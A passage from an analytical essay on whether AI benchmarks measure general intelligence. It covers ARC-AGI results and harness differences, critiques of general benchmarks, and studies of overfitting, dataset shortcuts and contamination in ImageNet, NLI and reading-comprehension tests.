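ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, in the same format but with rules that combine several steps. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it. A task takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 on the first version. OpenAI's o3, which had done so well on the first version, scored 3% on the second, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025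 contest, and the best scored 24%. Yet by July 2026 the leading commercial models scored above 90%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks, suspects that some of this progress came from extensive training on similar puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers could do this. A company has a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC style, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every new puzzle is close to one the model has practised.

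The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or the colours, but the model correctly referred to green and magenta in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data. It doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score. The exposure may also have been unintentional, since the public tasks and many discussions of them are on the internet.

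### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to work out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. Chollet had suggested something like this in 2019, because an interactive test lets the organisers measure how much experience a player needs.

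The score on each level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions that the system took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one lucky level from dominating the total. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

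Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation made the 110 private games harder and different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. It also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too alike.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them finished. The claim therefore means that each game can be solved by someone, but many people fail at some of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate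 is consistent with how the foundation selected the games.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The table shows how scores on the three versions changed, using figures from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, Willison's quotation and ARC Prize's results page. The contest entries ran under tight computing limits, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the commercial models.

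| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
| 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
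| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

### The two harnesses

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves, and controls what the model can remember.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI complained in July 2026 that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from its notes and a record of its moves. Once that record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.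 One setting keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

The foundation's second harness, the Provider Adapter, allows this kind of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same 55 private games. With the Provider Adapter, the model's reasoning effort setting made little difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with it set to "none". With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

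Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to this comparison and admits that TNW's own launch report had made it. The objection is correct, but the headline overstates it. With the same Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, so most of that improvement must have come from the model. With memory switched on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored nearly 100% on the harder private ones. Any differences in detail between the two memory set-ups are unlikely to explain such a gap.

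The Standard harness is fairer for ranking companies' models because they all play under the same conditions, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since nobody wiped the human testers' memories between moves. The foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is a reasonable demand, though a person who could keep only written notes would probably find the games much harder too.

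ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months before it was saturated, and other companies soon caught up with Astra. By November 2026 the foundation's results page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, compared with 99.95% for Astra. Astra's figure is its Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably come from that harness as well.

### What the fall of ARC-AGI-3 shows

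Chollet argues that a score by itself is poor evidence of intelligence. This argument does not depend on any system failing a test, so Astra's success cannot refute it. But many people who accept the argument also believe that systems built on deep learning are inefficient learners, and Astra's success counts against that belief.

The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating AI systems from people, since even a system that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person would. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, had equated action efficiency with learning efficiency. In line with this, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said in a statement included in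 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a meaningful step change, partly because of "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments.

By Chollet's formula, though, counting actions gives only half of the answer. It measures E, the experience that a system needs once it starts the game, but not P, the relevant knowledge that the system already had. People bring core knowledge and, in most cases, years of playing games. Astra may have brought practice on thousands of games of this kind. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper named this danger "domain-specific overfitting" at launch and said that the official leaderboard would try to discount it. But a company doesn't have to reveal its training data, and games make good training material because a computer can check whether the player has won.

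No direct evidence shows that OpenAI achieved Astra's score in this way, and the private games would have made that harder than it was with the earlier versions. But results for other models give some reason to worry. In October 2026 a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. If success on ARC-AGI-2 had reflected a general ability to handle new problems, these models should have done better on ARC-AGI-3's games, which members of the public can learn in minutes. Differences between harnesses may explain part of the gap, but much of the models' skill on ARC-AGI-2 seems to have been specific to its format. Astra's skill on ARC-AGI-3 might likewise be specific to small grid games.

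Some evidence counts against this view. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. This is a quite different kind of game, but it is a sequel, and players have written a lot about the original.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that the leading models have become much more efficient at learning unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3. This is a real but narrow gain in general intelligence, in the sense of the ability to learn. Testing the same models on new kinds of task that their developers did not anticipate would help show whether the gain extends further, and a fourth ARC benchmark in an unfamiliar format would be a good test.

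Cost also doesn't settle whether saturation shows skill or intelligence. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's formula leaves out computing costs, although he says one could add them.

The foundation says that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model is AGI. It points out that the games, unlike the real world, are closed-ended and follow fixed rules. Its staff had said the same beforehand, which counts against any charge that it is moving the goalposts. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturation would not mean AGI, but that "as long as the benchmark stands unsolved", people could be very confident that AGI had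 not arrived. He treated solving the benchmark as a necessary condition for AGI. The foundation had also emphasised the gap between people and machines. When it released its human data, it wrote in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The leading models now meet Donkers's condition, so sceptics need other evidence that AGI has not arrived.

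### Aptitude for one class of puzzle

Another objection is that ARC never measured general intelligence. All three versions consist of abstract patterns on coloured grids, with clear rules and right answers. A person could be excellent at these puzzles and still be poor at settling a dispute or planning a harvest.

In 2019, Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had established its validity, meaning that nobody had checked whether ARC scores predict performance outside the test. He still expected that a system with human-level ARC scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, because people's scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict how well they do at cognitive tasks in general. But he called his claims highly speculative and said they might prove as mistaken as earlier hopes about chess.

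Chollet's argument against chess as a test of machines also applies to ARC, which is a bigger problem than he acknowledged. He argued that skill at chess indicates general ability in people, who have to use general ability to acquire it, but not in machines, which may acquire it another way. Similarly, people who are good at abstract puzzles tend to be good at other things, but the same may not be true of machines. To show that a machine's ARC score predicts its other abilities, somebody would have to compare many machines on ARC and on real work.

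The foundation claims some predictive success for ARC. Its launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to identify precisely when reasoning models arrived, and that the same advance then made AI programming tools commercially successful. The timing fits, and ARC's scores stayed near zero for language models while other benchmarks saturated, which counts in its favour. But this is one episode, which the benchmark's creators picked out afterwards, and programming also suits models because a computer can check the answers, which has nothing to do with ARC's grids.

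Defenders of ARC could respond by adding more kinds of task, and the foundation says it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Critics of general benchmarks doubt that any finite list of tasks would be enough. They can point to Chollet's definition, which defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks and lets the evaluator choose that scope and how much weight to give each task.

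## The view that no finite benchmark can measure general ability

Raji and colleagues deny that any collection of tasks could represent general ability. If they are right, adding new kinds of task to a benchmark does not help. The title of their 2021 paper, "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", comes from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room, the Tall Hall and several other rooms until he reaches a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside.

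### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues set artificial general intelligence aside. They ask what they consider a logically prior question, which is whether a benchmark can show general ability even in one area, such as vision or language. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every dataset is specific, finite and bound to a context. It holds a limited number of examples that particular people collected at a particular time and place.
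2. A claim about general ability covers an open-ended range of tasks and contexts.
3. A score could support that claim only if the dataset represented the whole range.
4. Designers of "general" benchmarks did not choose their tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability, and no dataset could represent the whole range anyway.
5. So the score does not support the claim, however high it is.

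The evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from the history of ImageNet and GLUE. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that researchers in another field had built for another purpose. ImageNet's creators used twelve of its branches, including birds, vehicles and fruit. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching the web in Hindi instead of English would have produced quite different pictures of weddings or spices.

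GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, file format, and whether systems still had room to improve. Most of the surviving tasks involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. According to Raji and colleagues, GLUE barely tests negation or how context changes what a speaker means (as when "Can you pass the salt?" is a request).

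Suppose someone wanted to measure general knowledge of food, asked thirty friends for questions, and dropped those that were too easy or hard to mark. Even if the quiz were excellent, full marks would show only that a person knew the things these friends found interesting about food. Despite this limit on what a benchmark can show, Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its DeBERTa system had reached "an important milestone toward general AI" by exceeding the human score on SuperGLUE.

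### Finite tests and open-ended abilities

A finite benchmark can measure ability on a much larger set of tasks if it is a random sample of that set. A poll of 1,000 voters estimates the views of millions quite well because the pollster knows who the voters are and can pick among them at random. Similarly, there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and testing a system on a random thousand would show accurately how well it does on the rest. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample of them.

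Raji and colleagues explain why such a list is hard to make. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, but understanding what people say also takes knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. GLUE combined the two as if they were problems of the same size.

This argument is strong against the claim that a benchmark has *measured* general ability, but weaker against the claim that a high score is some evidence of it. A publisher can't test a translator on every possible book, but if she does well on a contract, a poem and a car manual, she will probably do well on a cookbook too. How far such an inference holds is an empirical question, which can't be settled by pointing out that the test is finite. A finite test can also provide good evidence *against* general ability. For example, a system that keeps misreading sentences containing "not" does not understand English in general, even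 if it scores well on everything else.

Whether the question is logically prior also depends on what "general" means. Someone who uses it to mean breadth can drop the claim of "language understanding" and say only that a system, like the imaginary Almanac, is good at 500 named tasks. Raji and colleagues do not object to that, as long as nobody treats the 500 tasks as covering everything.

Chollet wanted to replace existing tests with a better one that measures the acquisition of new skills, but Raji and colleagues reject the search for a single general benchmark and say that adding more tasks does not solve the problem. By that standard, BIG-bench is still not a measure of general ability, even with 204 tasks. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other methods, none of which produces a number for general ability. Researchers could write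 test items that systematically cover one skill at a time, examine what kinds of mistakes a system makes and which groups of people they affect, or remove parts of a system to see what each part contributes.

### How researchers construct benchmarks

Raji and colleagues concentrated on two famous cases, which might have been made with unusually little care. Bean and colleagues looked at a much larger set, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that did not test what language models can do, which left 522. From these, the expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

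One reviewer coded each article by answering a fixed set of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Reviewers coded a random 46 articles a second time, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so small differences between the percentages below don't mean much.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles offered a widely accepted one. Sampling was a bigger weakness. Only 17.1% drew even some of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, the method that polls rely on, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Over half used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning they defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked questions from it. This is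 better than taking whatever is available, but it leaves a good deal to the designer's judgment. Statistical comparisons of the results were rare.

Bean and colleagues illustrate how sampling can mislead with the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made up only of AIME problems would therefore never reveal that language models struggle with larger numbers.

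Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the ability precisely and measure it without also testing something irrelevant, such as the ability to follow a strict answer format. They should sample questions that represent the task and disclose the drawbacks of any data they reuse. They should prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability. Applying these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably inflated scores. They want anyone who uses it to make claims about "logical reasoning" to be clearer.

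Raji and colleagues would presumably welcome most of this advice, but it is easiest to follow for well-defined subjects, where their objection is weakest. A designer can say what grade-school mathematics includes and sample from it, but "reasoning", which 18.5% of the benchmarks address, is much harder to define. The review therefore supports a more modest conclusion than theirs, that many benchmarks are too loosely constructed to support broad claims. It doesn't show that a careful one would fail. The review also covers only conference articles, so it misses tests that companies released on their own.

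### The comparison with human tests

Exams and intelligence tests for people are finite too, and their scores predict things that are not on the test. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples, with 40,740 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.22 between general cognitive ability and job performance after statistical corrections. Earlier reviews had put the correlation at 0.51 and 0.31. A correlation of 0.22 is modest, since it means differences in test scores account for about 5% of the differences in performance. But it still refutes the idea that a finite test can't show anything beyond itself, because the scores help predict how well people will do at jobs that involve none of the test questions.

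Psychologists know this from testing people and then looking at how they performed at work. Whether the result applies to machines is a separate question. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their technical requirement is *measurement invariance*. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the hidden trait that the test should measure, and g a group of test-takers. The test is invariant for that group if

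F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the trait, where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, among test-takers with the same amount of the trait, membership of the group makes no difference to the answers. Suppose that a student and a language model reason equally well, but the model has read thousands of similar questions. The model will get more answers right, so the test is not invariant, and a higher score no longer indicates better reasoning.

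Sühr and colleagues illustrate the check with a personality test. On an item about whether the test-taker is inventive, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people, and about 6% when the researchers gave the test to GPT-4 a hundred times. This is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about tests of ability. A hundred runs of one model may be more like one person taking the test a hundred times than like a hundred people taking it, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They concede that treating a model as a population is disputable.

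The same problem can arise when we compare models. MMLU has 14,042 questions, of which 1,763 are about law and 303 about chemistry. If a company trains a model on legal texts and its law score rises by 20 points, its overall score rises by about 2.5 points. The same improvement in chemistry would add only 0.4. Sühr and colleagues reasonably think it absurd to say that the legal training raised the model's general intelligence.

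The evidence about people does not carry over to machines, but researchers can do the same kind of study on machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) seriously attempts this, using 18 scales for what a question demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge, and extra sources of difficulty such as how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers then tested 15 language models on these questions to estimate each model's level on each scale, which they could compare with the demands of a new question. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low.

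Zhou and colleagues report that the ratings predicted success on individual questions well, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks, and better than methods that don't use the scales. Finite tests of machines can therefore support some predictions beyond the tests themselves. But this doesn't show that a single benchmark can measure general ability, because the predictions came from a profile of many abilities and the new material still consisted of questions for language models. Zhou and colleagues also say that a model's average score on one mathematics benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another.

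### Benchmarks as rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks without claiming that they measure general ability. Hardt (2025) sets out the usual complaints, such as gaming and misleading comparisons between people and machines, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and he accepts them all in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He still thinks benchmarks worked, because they ranked models reliably even when the scores meant little. For instance, he helped create *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, and the main network designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on both.

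Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that a better rank on ImageNet indicates progress at image classification, but that ImageNet error rates do not show how often a system would misclassify images in general.

If Hardt is right, the claim about general intelligence loses its most quoted evidence, the comparison with people. Suppose the best system scores 96% on a set of photographs and people score 95%. On a new set, every system loses 11 points and people lose one. The systems keep their ranking, but the best one is now nine points behind people instead of one point ahead. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and people learn from very different material than any of the models.

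A ranking also gives only the order of systems, so it can show that the 2015 winner was better than the 2012 winner, but not how close either was to general intelligence. The researchers trained each design again from scratch on *ImageNot*, so the quality of the method carried over, not the skill of any finished system.

Raji and colleagues would add that a ranking affects which methods researchers try. In the 1960s, chess led many researchers to focus on searching through sequences of moves, which won games, and to neglect other problems and approaches. A method can therefore rank first partly because researchers put little work into the alternatives.

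Hardt says his defence does not extend straightforwardly to language models. Their developers train them on huge amounts of web text, so outsiders do not know how much each model has trained for a given task, and a worse model may score higher because it trained more. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They finish behind A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's average worsens to 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

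According to Hardt, a benchmark's ranking unavoidably becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes as its tasks become more diverse. This is a particular problem for general benchmarks, because diversity is supposed to make them general.

He proposes correcting for unequal practice by fine-tuning every model on the same examples of a task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a variant that needs no separate training data. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, when tested directly, but the rankings agreed much better after each model had adapted to the task. Differences in practice therefore seem to explain much of the original disagreement. Ranking models after equal preparation also comes closer to measuring general intelligence in the learning sense than ranking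 them as they come. But both benchmarks test mathematics, so the ranking might not hold for drafting a contract or planning a journey.

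## Whether the models solved the task or the test

Even on a narrow, well-defined task, a high score shows little if the system got it without doing the task. This can happen through overfitting, shortcuts or contamination, which researchers can tell apart because each leads to a different result on new questions.

Researchers overfit to a test set when they score many versions of a system on the same questions and keep the version that does best. Some of the winning versions were just lucky on those questions and should do worse on new ones. The scores of the most heavily tuned systems should drop the most.

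A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a model answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere. Testing it on new photographs collected in the same way won't reveal the shortcut, because most of the cows in them will be on grass too. Photographs of cows in other places, such as on a beach, would reveal it.

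Contamination means a model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. New questions should then lower the score, but only for models trained on the old ones.

Anyone who finds a lower score on new questions also has to rule out the possibility that the new questions are harder.

### New photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019 researchers had been tuning systems on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that much of the progress was overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this by making new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories.

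The researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period and asked crowdworkers to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did the work of the original student labellers. An earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), explains that CIFAR-10 suited the experiment because its images come from a larger collection with more detailed labels, which helped to keep the new images similar to the old ones. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

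Every system was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. With one guess per ImageNet image, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best system's from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, the best system lost 6 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

They split the difference between the old error and the new one into three parts:

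L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S is the error on the old test set and L_S′ the error on the new one. L_D and L_D′ are the errors the system would make on unlimited images like the old ones and the new ones, respectively. The first bracket measures overfitting, the second measures distribution shift, and the third measures the effect of chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most.

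To separate overfitting from distribution shift, the team compared older and newer systems. Newer systems came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have cost them more. In fact they lost slightly less. Accuracy on ImageNet roughly followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%,

so every point gained on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it brought about 1.7. The ranking hardly changed either. The best system on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet was 64th both times. Recht and colleagues concede that they can't exclude overfitting that cost every system about the same amount, but overfitting of that kind would not make progress look faster than it was.

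Ludwig Schmidt, a member of the team, described similar results in a lecture also called *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers who re-collected MNIST's test images, and others who reviewed 120 contests on the platform Kaggle, found little overfitting. This may be partly because systems make many of the same mistakes. If two systems get nearly the same images wrong, there is little room for luck in picking the better one.

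### Why the scores fell

If overfitting didn't cause the drop, the new photographs were probably harder. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten crowdworkers whether each photograph matched its label and used the answers to build three versions of the new test set. They removed wrongly labelled images from all three.

| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
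|---|---|---|
| To match the acceptance rates of the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with at least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most widely accepted images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning changed the scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks that came after AlexNet.

But the first version, which gave the headline result, should have been as easy as the original, since the original images had a similar acceptance rate, 71%. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that it was harder because some difficult images had passed as easy by chance. For example, if half of all workers would accept a blurry picture of a throne, there is about a 5% chance that at least eight out of ten will accept it, and the picture then passes as an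 easy one. Flickr's unfiltered photographs included many such pictures. ImageNet's photographs had already been checked once, so a high acceptance rate there was less often a fluke.

In their simplified model of the process, the share of the new test set that resembles ImageNet is

n / (n + α + β),

where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the spread of quality on Flickr. With ten workers, and the values of 2 that they use for illustration, the share is 10/14. The other two sevenths of the test set are like unfiltered Flickr photographs.

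When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the workers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. After the researchers corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

People who took both tests did not find the new images harder, which suggests that the drop in the systems' scores was not mostly an artefact. Schmidt and his colleagues trained five people on the categories, with a guide of about 400 pages, and gave credit for any correct label when a photograph showed several things. The best person scored 96.2% on the old images and about 97% on the new ones, while the best system of early 2020 fell from 96% to 90%. On new images of objects, leaving out animals and plants, the best person was 11 points ahead of the best system. Some of the five had helped to label the photographs,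 which may have helped them a little despite a six-month break before the test, but this can hardly explain a gap of 11 points.

### Clues in the wording of inference tests

The language benchmarks were harder to defend. Several of GLUE's tasks involve natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

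Researchers had produced hundreds of thousands of examples by showing crowdworkers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For the contradiction, a worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of her sticks, and for the neutral hypothesis, that she was selling them to help provide for her family.

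In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) noticed that hurried workers reused the same patterns. They put "not" or "nobody" into contradictions and added a purpose to neutral sentences. They also often used "sleeping" in contradictions, since it contradicts nearly any activity. The instructions probably added to the problem, because their sample entailment described two running dogs as "animals outdoors", and both words then became common in entailments.

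The researchers deleted the premises to measure how much these habits revealed the answers. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so any score above the level of guessing must come from a shortcut. A simple program that looked only at the words and word pairs in the hypothesis got 67.0% right on SNLI, the best-known dataset of this kind, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which is part of GLUE, the program got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

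This shows that the shortcut existed, but not that the leading systems used it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test questions into easy ones, which their program had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best system they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

They conclude that such systems rely heavily on the clues, and the gap supports this. But the leading systems' scores on the hard questions indicate that they were using the premise as well. A system that used only the program's clues would have scored close to zero on those questions, because the program had got every one of them wrong.

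The clues were hard to remove. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference questions written by language models also contain them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes continuing work on making models ignore the clues in SNLI.

### Tests on which the shortcut misleads

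Testing a model without the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on both sentences. In MultiNLI, for example, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed. The training data contain 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a system that follows the rule gets about 89% of them right.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, a test to catch systems that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs that test this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

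The system only has to say whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing scores 50%. On the pairs that break a rule, a system that is just bad at grammar should therefore score about 50%, while one that follows the rule should score about 0%. The four systems in the experiment, including a version of BERT, mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, and they were almost always right on the pairs that fit the rules. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

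Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%, but they did equally well on both halves, so they were not following the rules. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the systems on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new sentences made from the HANS templates, about 8% more data. BERT now did very well on HANS, which shows that the network could learn the relevant grammar but had little need for it to fit the original training data. Its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the benchmark barely distinguished a version of BERT that ignored who did what to whom from one that mostly took it into account.

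Retraining also fixed only part of the problem. When the researchers left some types of sentence out of the retraining data, BERT handled some of those types but scored 0% on others. It seems to have replaced its old rule of thumb with a new one about passive sentences.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang had used a similar idea on SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) sets out their method step by step. Suppose a passage describes a composer who moved to Prague in 1870, and the question is which city the composer moved to in 1870. The method first alters the question, for instance by changing the composer to a painter and 1870 to 1890. It then generates a fake answer of the right type, such as Chicago, and combines it with the altered question to form the statement "The painter moved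 to Chicago in 1890." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and the sentence is added to the end of the passage.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (2017) tested sixteen systems on passages from the SQuAD benchmark, with a misleading sentence added to each passage. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the added sentence was about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. The right answer is still Prague. A system that understood the passage should ignore the added sentence, but one that looks for a city near words from the question may pick Chicago. The systems' average F1 score fell from 75% to 36% when the sentences were added. These systems came before BERT, so the experiment does not show how the ones that later passed the human score would have done.

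Training on such passages doesn't easily fix the problem either. If the misleading sentence always comes last, a system can learn to ignore the last sentence, so the 2018 paper put it in random places.

### The Winograd schemas

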